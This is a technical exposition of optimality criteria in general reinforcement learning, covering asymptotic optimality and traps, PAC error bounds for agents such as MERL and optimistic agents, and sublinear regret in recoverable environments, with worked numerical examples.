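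3. By the No Heaven Assumption, the agent's value eventually stays below 1 by some fixed amount. In ν, however, the missing step would give it value 1. The gap in ν therefore does not go to zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. So the behaviour described in step 2 has probability 0.
4. For m = 1, the agent is one step from completing a run every time C occurs. If it stopped after n − 1 runs, it would behave as in step 2. So it completes infinitely many runs of one step. Each of these leaves it one step short of a run of two steps, so by the same argument it completes infinitely many of those as well, and so on for every m.
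5. Now suppose destruction is accessible infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent carries out the destructive plan infinitely often. Each run that does not overlap with earlier ones destroys it with a probability of at least ε, so its chance of surviving N runs is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero.

With a 1% risk per attempt, the agent survives 100 attempts with probability 37% and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.004%.

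The No Heaven Assumption matters in step 3 because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward has almost nothing to gain from looking for a hypothetical environment with maximal rewards. Cohen and colleagues point out that we could let an agent stop exploring by giving it near-maximal rewards forever, in a way it can recognize, but that this would amount to freezing its policy. They also report that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even without the assumption.

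### What "incapacitated" covers

The word "incapacitated" suggests an outcome nearly as bad as destruction. Cohen and colleagues defend the word for advanced agents in the real world, which normally have many ways to destroy themselves. They note that even a pen gives a patient in a psychiatric hospital this capacity, so an agent without it must have lost much of its freedom to act. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the capacity to destroy itself.

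The formal condition is broader than this defence. Destruction also becomes inaccessible if someone fences off the only cliff, if the danger existed only once and the agent got past it, or if the risk shrinks toward zero with repeated attempts. Suppose the first α destroys the agent with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16, and so on. An agent that takes α forever survives with probability 1/2. The risk eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, so by the definition a surviving agent is incapacitated, although it can still do everything it could do before.

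The theorem therefore shows that an asymptotically optimal agent does not survive a recurring danger that stays equally serious, but not that every such agent is eventually destroyed.

### Exploring less often

In the example, the agent can survive longer by making its experiments rarer, but it can't survive forever if it never stops experimenting. Suppose it takes α at step t with probability 1/t. By step 1,000,000 it has taken α only about 14 times on average, and its chance of having survived is about 87%. That chance falls to one half after about 10³⁰ steps. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent would take α infinitely often if it kept surviving, and its chance of surviving forever is therefore zero.

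If the agent instead explores with probability 1/t², it survives forever with a probability of about 98%. But after taking α at the first step, it has a 50% chance of never taking it again. If it never does, its gap stays near 1/2 in ν₂, where the second α leads to reward 1 forever. Lower exploration probabilities can keep the agent safe for as long as is likely to matter, but they keep it safe forever only if they fall so fast that the agent is no longer asymptotically optimal.

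Even the rate 1/t is too low for the class of all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues observe that an agent with this rate may fail to learn about opportunities that arise only at exponentially growing intervals. If α can lead to the high reward only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent has a 29% chance of never taking α at those steps.

Weak asymptotic optimality lets the agent avoid some of these risks. Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem for it, in which the dangerous situation must occur regularly, meaning that its share of all steps stays above some positive number. A danger that comes up at every hundredth step qualifies, but one that comes up only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not. A weakly optimal agent can decline the risk at such rare steps because the reward it misses does not affect its long-run average gap, whereas a strongly optimal agent has to keep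 taking the risk.

Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, the form that Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling. The argument still works in the example, where α is always available, because if the agent had a positive probability of stopping permanently after n − 1 attempts, its expected gap in νₙ would not go to zero.

The existing agents also took such risks in a small experiment. Cohen and colleagues added traps to the kind of maze described in the previous section and ran BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq 20 times each. Each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on, while a dispenser gave at most 1. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. Their prior gave each tile a 25% chance of being a trap and a 25% chance of being a dispenser, so by that prior alone, entering an unknown tile was a very bad bet. The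 planner was again limited to six steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about ideal versions of these agents, but it illustrates how agents can explore despite an obvious risk.

### Classes that escape the theorem

The proof requires the class to contain the environments in which one more attempt leads to paradise. In a smaller class, the agent can learn to avoid a danger. Suppose the agent in the example considers only the true environment and ν₁ to ν₁₀. After ten attempts at α without a reward, it knows which environment it is in and never takes α again. Its chance of surviving all ten attempts is about 90%. If the class goes up to ν₁₀₀, the chance of survival is 37%, and if it contains every νₙ, the chance is zero.

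If α is never better than β in any environment of the class, the agent never has to try α, but the designer has to know this in advance. Cohen and colleagues stress that their result applies to every agent that cannot rule out any computable environment beforehand.

Theorists more often avoid the problem by considering only ergodic environments, where an agent can try everything without lasting harm. Cohen and colleagues accept that their theorem in one sense justifies this assumption, since so little is possible without it, but they doubt that results based on it are relevant to the real world. They point out that an algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution, whereas one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it disregards irreversible mistakes.

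People deal with the problem partly by making the environment safer. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic in the respects that matter, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognize which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate, but an adult who never investigates them is not asymptotically optimal.

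### The agent or the demand

The theorem applies to every agent that meets the criterion, so a better way of exploring cannot avoid the result. Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is undesirable in dangerous environments. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. Asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might always be missing out on something enormous.

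Theorists already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps where traps exist. Asymptotic optimality is a comparatively modest criterion, which makes the case against it stronger. It requires only that an agent eventually do as well as it still can, but an agent that meets even this requirement is destroyed where there are traps.

Cohen and colleagues therefore think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it decides that the risk is not worth taking. Suppose action β always gives a reward of 1/2, and action α leads to reward 1 forever with probability p and to reward 0 forever otherwise. A Bayes-optimal agent takes α only if p is greater than 1/2. An asymptotically optimal agent has to take an action that is always available and might bring permanent reward, however small the chance.

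This argument defends Bayesian agents only where exploration is dangerous. Experiments do no lasting harm in Orseau's proof or in the earlier example of an agent that makes its last attempt at step 100. An agent that stops exploring in such cases is not avoiding destruction, though stopping may still be right by its own beliefs. Whether stopping is wise depends on how good the prior is, and requiring asymptotic optimality was attractive because it seemed to remove the need to judge the prior.

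In a forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of the paper's authors calls the result "nothing too surprising" and concludes that, because exploration isn't safe, an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted party. A later section discusses guarantees for agents that do this.

### Any finite stretch of time is ignored

Leike calls his optimality notions "tail events" because no finite number of steps affects whether a policy meets them. So even where nothing can destroy the agent, it may waste its first million steps, like the lazy agent in the previous section.

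This is hard to reconcile with discounting. With γ = 0.9, less than 10^(−45,757) of the discount weight lies beyond the first million steps. Even with γₜ = 1/t², which makes the agent look much further ahead, the share is less than a millionth. An agent that wastes the first million steps therefore loses almost all the value it could have had, measured from the start. An agent that acts optimally for a million steps and then receives no more reward has almost the highest possible value at the start, yet it fails the criterion whenever some reward remains available.

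The two judgements differ because the value at step t is divided by the remaining weight Γₜ. Without this division, the values of all policies would shrink to zero, and every policy would be asymptotically optimal. Dividing by Γₜ makes each step count as a new starting point, so the criterion depends only on how well the agent does from later and later starting points.

How much this matters depends on what discounting represents. Suppose γ = 0.9 means that the interaction has a 10% chance of ending after each step. Then the chance that it continues beyond step 100 is about 0.003%, and the guarantee of asymptotic optimality applies to a time the agent will almost certainly never reach. The guarantee is more useful if discounting only keeps infinite sums finite and the agent will run for a very long time.

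Wasted time does more harm when the environment has traps. In a recoverable environment, an agent that acts badly for a million steps loses at most a million units of reward, which becomes negligible over a long enough life. Where mistakes can be permanent, the agent may enter a trap during those steps, lose reward forever, and still satisfy the criterion. Leike would prefer finite-time guarantees, such as precise regret bounds or a known convergence rate, but he considers them impossible in the general setting without additional assumptions.

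## Probably approximately correct performance

An asymptotically optimal agent may waste any finite number of steps before it starts to act well. The criterion of probably approximately correct (PAC) performance adds a deadline. For every tolerance ε and every risk δ, there must be a time t₀ such that, in every environment μ in the class,

P(V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) < ε for all t ≥ t₀) > 1 − δ.

The deadline t₀ may depend on ε and δ but not on μ, because the designer does not know μ. For example, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the designer could promise in advance that the agent has a better than 99% chance of staying within 0.05 of the optimal value from step 10,000 on.

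### What the deadline adds

Any policy that meets this criterion is also strongly asymptotically optimal. For a fixed ε, the probability that the gap reaches ε infinitely often is smaller than every δ, so it is zero. Applying this to ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shows that, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays below each of these numbers and so goes to zero.

The converse holds only for one environment at a time. If the gap goes to zero with probability 1 in μ, there is a time after which it stays below ε with probability more than 1 − δ, but this time may depend on μ. In a finite class, the latest of these times is a deadline for all environments, so the two criteria are equivalent. An infinite class may have no latest time, so Inq, the strongly asymptotically optimal agent of Cohen and colleagues, has a deadline in each environment but not necessarily a common one.

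Leike notes that PAC results usually also require the deadline to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ, which he calls impossible in general environments. Leike and colleagues say more cautiously that concrete rates are "likely impossible" for very large classes. Neither text gives a proof, but we can derive one from the earlier class in which a better path opens late. No single deadline, polynomial or not, works for every environment in that class.

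In that class, γ is 0.9 and action β always gives a reward of 1/4. In environment νₖ, taking α seven times in a row leads to a reward of 1 per step if the agent starts at step k or later. In ν∞, it never leads to any reward.

1. Suppose some policy has a common deadline t₀ for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Choose any step k ≥ t₀.
2. Before step k, the agent receives the same percepts in νₖ and ν∞, so every history hₖ has the same probability in both. In each environment the gap at step k is below 0.05 with a probability of more than 90%, so there is a history after which it is below 0.05 in both.
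3. Let d be the number of steps the agent then waits before its next unbroken run of seven α's, and let x be the expected value of 0.9ᵈ. In νₖ, the agent loses at least 0.28 · (1 − x) by waiting. In ν∞, it loses at least 0.13 · x by making the attempt.
4. The first loss is below 0.05 only if x is above 0.82, so the agent has to start exploring almost immediately. The second is below 0.05 only if x is below 0.39. No policy can satisfy both conditions, even if it chooses actions at random.

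Because k can be any step after the deadline, the agent would have to explore at nearly every step from t₀ on. It would lose most of its reward in ν∞ by doing so.

### Counting errors instead

A common deadline can be impossible even in a class of tiny MDPs. Suppose an MDP has two states. In the first, the agent gets no reward and has an unknown probability q of moving to the second state at each step. In the second, it plays one of the deterministic slot machines L and R forever. It has to guess which arm to pull first, and with γ = 0.9 this leaves a gap of at least 0.05 at one of the two machines. The agent only has to guess once, but however late the deadline is, it will probably make that guess after the deadline if q is small enough.

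PAC results for MDPs usually limit the number of errors rather than the time of the last one. An error is a step at which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimal value. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) applies this measure to general environments. A policy has sample complexity Λ if, in every environment in the class, the probability of more than Λ errors is below δ. An agent that makes no errors from step t₀ onward makes fewer than t₀ errors in total, but an agent that makes at most Λ errors may make them arbitrarily late.

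### Bounds for finite classes

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag assume that the true environment is one of N known candidates, which may have traps and may depend on the whole past. Their agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), works as follows:

1. Consider the optimal policies of the remaining candidates, and find the policy and the two candidates for which the forecasts of reward over the next d steps differ most. The number d is roughly an effective horizon.
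2. If the forecasts differ by more than ε/4, follow that policy for d steps and compare the reward with both forecasts.
3. Otherwise, take the action that is optimal in the first remaining candidate.
4. Drop a candidate once its forecasts have been wrong by more than chance can plausibly explain.

Histories never recur, so MERL tests forecasts of total reward instead of estimates of how often an action leads from one state to another, which algorithms for MDPs usually test.

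With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of errors is at most of the order of

N/(ε²(1 − γ)) · log²(N/(δε)),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. (The paper has (1 − γ)³ in place of 1 − γ because its values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ).) There is also a lower bound. For some classes of N environments, no algorithm can guarantee fewer errors than the order of

N/(ε²(1 − γ)) · log(1/δ).

This bound comes from a class of environments with N actions, where a different action is slightly better than the rest in each environment. Trying one action gives almost no information about the others, so the number of errors must grow in proportion to N.

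For ten environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound with its explicit constants is about 12 trillion errors. The constants in the proof give a figure about 14 times larger. Without constants, the two formulas above give about 580,000 and 30,000. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the number of errors grows than for predicting it.

MERL also requires ε and δ in advance. Once the remaining candidates' forecasts are similar enough, it stops exploring and may stay slightly below the optimal value forever, so its error bound does not guarantee asymptotic optimality.

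### Infinite classes

An infinite class can still have an error bound if finitely many environments can represent all the others. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy has in them after any history. If the class is compact under this distance, then for every ε, finitely many balls of radius ε cover it. A modified MERL tests these balls instead of single environments. The bound stays the same, except that N is the number of balls and an error is now a gap of more than 2ε. For example, the class of all two-armed slot machines is compact, because similar payout rates lead to similar values.

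The class with the late-opening paths is not compact. One agent takes α seven times from step k on, and then continues only if it got a reward. Its value is 0.53 in νₖ but only 0.12 in any environment whose path opens later. So any two of these environments are at least 0.41 apart, and a ball of radius 0.2 contains at most one of them.

Lattimore and colleagues state that for some non-compact classes, such as the class of all computable environments, no agent has a finite error bound. They cite counterexamples by Lattimore and Hutter for deterministic policies, but a simple construction also covers random ones. For any policy with two actions and any number n, a table can list the action the policy is less likely to take after each history of fewer than n steps. The environment gives a reward of 1 for the listed action and 0 for the other, and after step n it always gives 1. The table is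 finite, so the environment is computable. With γ = 0.9, the agent's value is at least 0.05 below the optimal value at each of the first n steps. The agent therefore makes at least n errors for any ε below 0.05, and n can be as large as we like.

But not every non-compact class is this difficult. In the late-opening class, an agent could take α with probability 0.19 at every step until it finds an open path. In ν∞ its value is always 0.0475 below optimal, which is not an error for ε = 0.05. In νₖ it needs about 138,000 steps on average to find the path after it opens, regardless of k. It makes errors only during this search and in a few dozen steps before the opening, so a common error bound exists although a common deadline does not. A deterministic agent cannot achieve such a bound, because it makes an error each time it starts a run of seven α's in ν∞. An error bound would therefore allow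 only finitely many attempts, and the agent would miss any path that opens after the last one.

### Optimistic agents

MERL explores wherever forecasts differ, even if the result cannot matter. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, consider this irrational. If one option is known to yield between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent has no reason to investigate the first. An option that yields between 0.2 and 0.85 may be worth trying, because it could be the best.

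In a finite class of deterministic environments, their optimistic agent picks the one with the highest achievable value among those consistent with the history so far. It follows the optimal policy for that environment until a percept rules the environment out. The agent uses no prior weights, so in the earlier slot machine example it tries the right arm however small the chance that this arm is better. A Bayes-optimal agent does not try the right arm if that chance is only 4%.

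If the chosen environment is wrong but the agent never finds out, the agent receives all the rewards it expected. No remaining environment allows more reward, and the true environment is always among the remaining ones, so the agent acts optimally despite its mistake.

The same argument limits the number of errors. If the chosen environment survives for another effective horizon, the agent collects nearly everything it was promised, so its value is within ε of the optimal value. It can make errors only during the last effective horizon before a refutation. Since the true environment is never refuted, there are at most N − 1 refutations, and the number of errors is at most

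(N − 1) · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ).

An earlier version of this bound, in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, had N in place of N − 1.

For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 faces one of three slot machines, each with three arms.

| | Left arm | Right arm | Middle arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Machine 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Machine 3 | 0 | 0.8 for the first 100 pulls, then 0 | 0.5 |

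Suppose the agent is at machine 3. Machine 1 would give the most reward, so the agent first pulls left and gets nothing, which rules out machine 1. It now acts as if it were at machine 2 and pulls right. For the next 100 steps it gets 0.8 each time, as it would if it knew it was at machine 3. At step 102 the right arm gives nothing. This rules out machine 2, and from then on the agent pulls the middle arm.

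For ε = 0.02, the first step is an error because the agent loses 0.08 in value. The mistake at step 102 lowers the agent's value by 0.05 at that step and by less at earlier steps, because of discounting. The loss exceeds 0.02 only from step 94 to step 102. The agent therefore makes ten errors, while the bound allows 78. If the right arm failed after a million pulls instead of 100, the agent would still make ten errors, but nine of them would happen about a million steps after the first.

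Sunehag and Hutter improve the bound for environments made up of laws that each predict part of the next percept. Suppose each observation has 20 features, and each feature is either always 0 or always 1. There are about a million such environments but only 40 laws, two for each feature. A wrong prediction refutes a law and every environment that contains it. The true environment's 20 laws are never refuted, so at most 20 can be. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, counting laws instead of environments reduces the error bound from about 41 million to about 780.

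In stochastic environments, a single percept may not rule out any environment, so the optimistic agent drops an environment when it gives the history less than z times the probability that the best-fitting environment does. With probability at least 1 − z(N − 1), for every ε > 0, the agent's gap eventually stays below ε. For ten environments and z = 0.001, this probability is 99.1%. However, the theorem does not limit the number of errors. Sunehag and Hutter prove a bound like MERL's for an optimistic agent that uses MERL's rule for dropping environments, but only if the agent values only the next reward. They conjecture that the bound also holds for agents that also value later rewards.

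### A trap costs only a few errors

Whether it sets a deadline or limits the number of errors, the PAC criterion evaluates the agent from the agent's own history, as asymptotic optimality does. In the two-action example, an agent that takes α in μ₁ therefore makes only one error, at the first step, and every policy meets the PAC criterion with t₀ = 2.

An agent that tries to minimize its errors may even have a reason to enter a trap. Suppose the environments used to prove MERL's lower bound also had a button that ends all rewards forever. An agent that presses it at the first step makes one error, while an agent that looks for the best action may make thousands. Lattimore and colleagues recognize this problem. MERL would not go straight to the trap, so its sample complexity in such classes tends to be poor, but they consider this a fault of the criterion rather than of MERL.

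Sunehag and Hutter likewise warn that an agent could achieve optimality by destroying itself. They regard error bounds as evidence that an agent learns well from experience, not that it performs well, so they also require it to choose rationally. This requirement excludes some obviously bad choices, but they acknowledge that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in general environments.

### Finite MDPs

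Error bounds are much better for finite MDPs, because states recur and the agent can learn about each action separately. Leike reports a bound for discounted MDPs of the order of

T/(ε²(1 − γ)) · log(1/δ),

where T is the number of transitions with positive probability, and smaller logarithmic factors are again left out. (This formula is also adjusted to values between 0 and 1.)

An MDP with ten states and two actions, in which each action can lead to two possible next states, has T = 40. To apply MERL, we would have to list the possible MDPs. Even if we know which transitions are possible and distinguish only ten values for each of the 20 unknown probabilities, there are 10²⁰ candidates. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the main factor in the error bound is 40,000 for the MDP algorithm and 10²³ for MERL. MERL's analysis treats the candidates as unrelated, although an observed transition is evidence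 about all the MDPs that give it the same probability. Sunehag and Hutter's bound uses laws to exploit the same kind of structure.

Much of this advantage disappears if the agent cannot observe the state. For finite partially observable MDPs, Lattimore and colleagues cite bounds that grow exponentially and cannot be improved much.

The PAC bounds for discounted MDPs do not assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Lattimore and colleagues point out that regret bounds for undiscounted rewards do need some such assumption. This is because an agent that enters a trap adds only a few errors to its count, but its regret keeps growing for as long as it stays there.

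## Sublinear regret

Regret measures how much reward the agent loses in total, not how often it acts badly. The regret Rₘ is the highest expected sum of undiscounted rewards that any policy achieves in the true environment over m steps, minus the agent's expected sum. The comparison policy may differ for each m.

Regret is sublinear if Rₘ/m, the average loss per step, goes to zero as m grows. The total loss may still grow without limit. If the regret is √m, for example, the agent has lost 10 units of reward after 100 steps and 1,000 after a million, but its average loss has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001. If the regret is m/10, the average loss stays at 0.1, so the regret is not sublinear.

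Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret compares the agent with a policy that has been in control since step 1 and never made the agent's mistakes. In the earlier example, an agent can earn 0.1 per step inside the trap and 0.9 outside it. An agent that falls in can be asymptotically optimal, but after a million steps its regret is about 800,000. An agent that stays outside and collects 0.85 per step has a regret of 50,000. Both regrets are linear, but the better agent has the lower one.

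### Linear regret in the two-action example

The wrong first action is α in μ₁ and β in μ₂, and it loses the agent a reward of 1 at every step. This gives the following regrets.

| Policy | Regret in μ₁ | Regret in μ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| α first | m | 0 |
| β first | 0 | m |
| α with probability p | pm | (1 − p)m |

The two regrets always add up to m, so at least one of them is m/2 or more, whatever p is.

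Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in every environment in the class. The class of all computable environments contains both μ₁ and μ₂, so it is not learnable.

### Rates where mistakes can be undone

In a bandit with k arms, every algorithm has a worst-case regret over m steps of at least the order of √(km). To see why, suppose that one arm pays out more often than the others by a small margin Δ. The agent needs about 1/Δ² pulls of each arm to notice the difference, or k/Δ² pulls in all. If Δ is about √(k/m), this takes all m steps, and the agent loses about Δ per step, for a total of about √(km). With a larger margin, the agent would find the best arm sooner, and with a smaller one, it would lose less by missing it. For ten arms and a million steps, √(km) is about 3,160, or 0.3% of the highest possible reward.

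For MDPs with S states and A actions, the lower bound is on the order of √(DSAm), where D is the diameter. The diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. It matters because an agent has to travel to a distant state to test an action there, and may have to travel back if the test fails.

In an environment with S states, A actions and diameter D, the UCRL algorithm guarantees a regret of at most the order of D · S · √(Am) after m steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is sublinear for any finite diameter, but the bound can take a long time to become useful. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 100, the bound without its constant and logarithmic factors exceeds m until step 10 million, and is a tenth of m after a billion steps.

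As *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) notes, the diameter is finite if and only if the MDP is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. (Leike calls such MDPs weakly communicating. In most of the literature on regret, that term also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does.) If two rooms are connected by a door that opens from only one side, the diameter is infinite and UCRL's bound guarantees nothing.

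The lower bound shows that a very large finite diameter can be almost as bad as an infinite one. According to *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023), the bound holds if S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 · log(S)/log(A), and m is at least DSA. For a large enough m, we can therefore choose an MDP with a diameter of about m/(SA), which makes the bound √(DSAm) of order m. So although UCRL has sublinear regret in each communicating MDP, no single sublinear bound holds for all of them. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) concludes more generally that nontrivial regret bounds require some restriction on how an MDP's states are connected. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still assumes that the agent can reach every state.

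Sublinear regret is also possible in some environments whose states the agent does not know in advance. Leike cites a result for a countable class of rules that each turn a history into a state. If the resulting MDP is weakly communicating, an agent can achieve regret of order m^(2/3) after m steps. Ignoring constants, this is 10,000 after a million steps.

### States that may be out of reach

An infinite diameter does not always mean there is a trap, because a designer may have listed states that the agent can never reach. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of the video game Breakout. A wall with a hole in the middle is a valid state, but a player who starts with a dense wall can never reach it. In a standard taxi test problem, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable.

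UCRL assumes that unvisited states give the highest possible reward, and that its actions lead there with the highest probability consistent with the data. It therefore keeps trying to reach unreachable states, and its regret grew linearly in the taxi problem.

Fruit and colleagues' own algorithm, TUCRL, stops treating an action as a possible route to new states once the agent has tried it about √(t/(SA)) times by step t without reaching one. With ten states and four actions, the threshold is 10 attempts at step 4,000 and 100 attempts at step 400,000. Because the threshold keeps rising, the agent occasionally tries such actions again. Its regret is of order √m, apart from logarithmic factors, and depends on the diameter of the reachable part rather than of the whole environment.

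The guarantee assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This allows unreachable states but rules out traps, so the guarantee does not cover the two-action example.

Even without traps, the agent loses some reward by not knowing which states it can reach. Suppose action d always gives a reward of 1/2. Action b gives no reward, but with probability ε it takes the agent to a state where it can get a reward of 1 at every step. If ε is 0, that state is unreachable, and the agent loses 1/2 each time it takes b instead of d.

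In communicating MDPs, UCRL's regret eventually grows only logarithmically. To achieve this here when ε = 0, an agent can take b only about ln m times in m steps. But if ε is 0.01, the agent needs about 100 attempts to reach the better state, which take about e¹⁰⁰ steps at this rate, or more than 10⁴³. An agent that takes b about √m times makes 100 attempts within 10,000 steps, but its regret for ε = 0 is of order √m. Fruit and colleagues prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret for ε = 0 needs, for some positive ε, more than polynomially many steps in 1/ε to bring its regret below m/6.

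Some algorithms do better because they receive an upper bound on the bias span in advance. The bias span is the difference in total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst, if the agent acts optimally. It can be finite even when the diameter is infinite, as in the example with ε = 0, where it is 1/2. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) states its guarantees in terms of the bias span.

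### Recoverable environments

General environments have no states between which one could measure a diameter. Leike instead compares what the agent can still achieve after different pasts. An environment μ is recoverable if

sup |E(V*(μ, hₜ) | π*) − E(V*(μ, hₜ) | π)| → 0 as t → ∞.

Here π* is the policy with the highest discounted value in μ, and the supremum is over all policies π. The first term is the value the agent can expect from step t on if it has acted optimally from the beginning. The second is the value it can expect from step t on if it followed π until then and acts optimally afterward. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the two approaches zero as t grows, however badly the agent acted before step t.

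Bandits are recoverable because earlier pulls do not affect later payouts. The two-action example is not recoverable, because in both environments the value at every later step is 1 after one history and 0 after another.

Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discount function. Suppose that after its worst mistake, the agent needs ten steps without reward to get back to a reward of 1 per step. If it starts the return at step t, it loses the following share of its value.

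| Discount function | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γₜ = 0.9ᵗ | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| γₜ = 1/t² | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

If the horizon grows, ten steps eventually account for almost none of the remaining weight. Leike notes that every finite, weakly communicating, partially observable MDP is then recoverable.

Under geometric discounting, the horizon and the loss both stay constant. An environment is then recoverable only if recovery gets faster over time, for instance if the way back shortens from ten steps to five and eventually to none. Leike and colleagues therefore call recoverability a very strong assumption here. Some environments, such as bandits, still meet it, but an ordinary maze where the agent has to walk back from a dead end does not.

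### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues proved that in a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The theorem requires the discount function to have weights that are all positive and never increase, and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age.

1. Choose a small ε. Since the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, its expected value is eventually close to the optimal value on its own histories.
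2. Since the environment is recoverable, that optimal value is close to the optimal value on the histories of any other policy. So there is a step t₀ after which no comparison policy is ahead of the agent by more than ε in expected discounted value.
3. One can write an undiscounted sum of rewards as a weighted sum of discounted sums that start at different steps. The first two conditions ensure that this is possible with weights that are not negative. The bounds from step 2 then add up to a bound on regret.
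4. The result is that the regret over m steps is at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + Hₘ(ε) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

After division by m, the first and last terms vanish as m grows, and ε can be as small as we like.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and t₀ = 1,000. The effective horizon is 29 steps, so the regret over a million steps is at most about 51,000, or 0.051 per step. To lower the average, we have to choose a smaller ε, and t₀ may then be much later. The theorem does not bound t₀, so it gives no rate.

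### What the discount function has to do with it

The agent maximizes discounted reward, while regret counts every reward equally. If some steps have little or no discount weight, the agent can lose reward there without lowering its value.

Suppose a slot machine has one arm that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and all even-numbered steps have weight zero. An agent that pulls the worse arm on every even step always has optimal value, but its regret after m steps is about m/2. Positive weights don't prevent this. If each even step t has weight 0.9ᵗ/t and each odd step has weight 0.9ᵗ, the gap between the same agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero, but its regret is still about m/2. The second condition rules this out because it doesn't allow the weight to rise from an even step to the next odd step.

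The theorem still holds for γₜ = 1/t², where the horizon is proportional to the agent's age. Leike's condition on the horizon excludes this case because such an agent might repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its life exploring. But optimality in mean requires such long experiments to become improbable, so they contribute less and less to expected regret. The last term of the bound allows for the comparison policy doing worse than the agent after step m. If we let the comparison policy act optimally from then on, recoverability makes this term small compared with the horizon.

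The theorem fails for horizons that grow much faster. Suppose the weight remaining at step t is 1/(1 + log₂ t), so that half of it lies beyond step 2t². At the same slot machine, an agent pulls the worse arm from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 for n = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the better arm at all other times. When each bad period starts, it contains only 1/(n + 2) of the remaining weight, so the gap goes to zero. But by the end of each bad period, the agent has pulled the worse arm in more than half of its steps.

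### When the discounted-optimal policy has linear regret

In a recoverable environment, the policy with the highest discounted value also has sublinear regret. Without recoverability it may not, even when the agent knows the environment. Suppose the agent must first choose between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by 0 forever, and a reward of 0 for ten steps followed by 1 forever. With γ = 0.9, the first option has value 0.65 and the second 0.35. The discounted-optimal policy takes the first, and its regret over m steps is m − 20 for any m above 20.

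Leike and colleagues call recoverability necessary for this reason. It is necessary for a general theorem of this kind, but not for every case of sublinear regret. If a reliable sign marks the trap in the two-action example, an agent that reads the sign first loses very little, even though the environment is still not recoverable.

### Thompson sampling and the converse

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class. If the discount function meets the three conditions, Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class, so every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable.

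Only the true environment has to be recoverable. An agent that considers all computable environments, including those with traps, still has sublinear regret if the true environment has no traps. A Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior has no such guarantee. The theorem also applies to Inq under geometric discounting, because strong asymptotic optimality implies optimality in mean.

The converse of the theorem is false. Agent A, which pulls the worse arm of this slot machine only at steps that are powers of two, makes 20 mistakes in a million steps, so its regret is 20, but it is not asymptotically optimal in mean. An agent's regret can be sublinear however serious its mistakes are, as long as they become rare.

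### How quickly the agent must be able to recover

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* drops discounting and judges an agent by its long-run average reward. Its main condition is value-stability. Roughly, an environment is value-stable if an agent that takes any k actions and then learns what the environment is can catch up with one that acted optimally from the start, to within a loss that grows more slowly than k. The rewards must also average out at a rate that does not depend on the past.

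For every countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy reaches the best possible average reward in all of them with probability 1. In the deterministic case, it works like this:

1. The agent acts on the first environment on its list that fits the history, until its average reward is close to the best that environment allows.
2. It then tries the first environment that promises a higher average.
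3. If the promised rewards do not come, it rules that environment out. If they do come, it goes back to the first hypothesis and alternates between the two, demanding a closer match each time, until one of them fails.

The agent never stops making such trials. Each one loses little reward compared with the time already elapsed, so the average reward still converges to the optimum.

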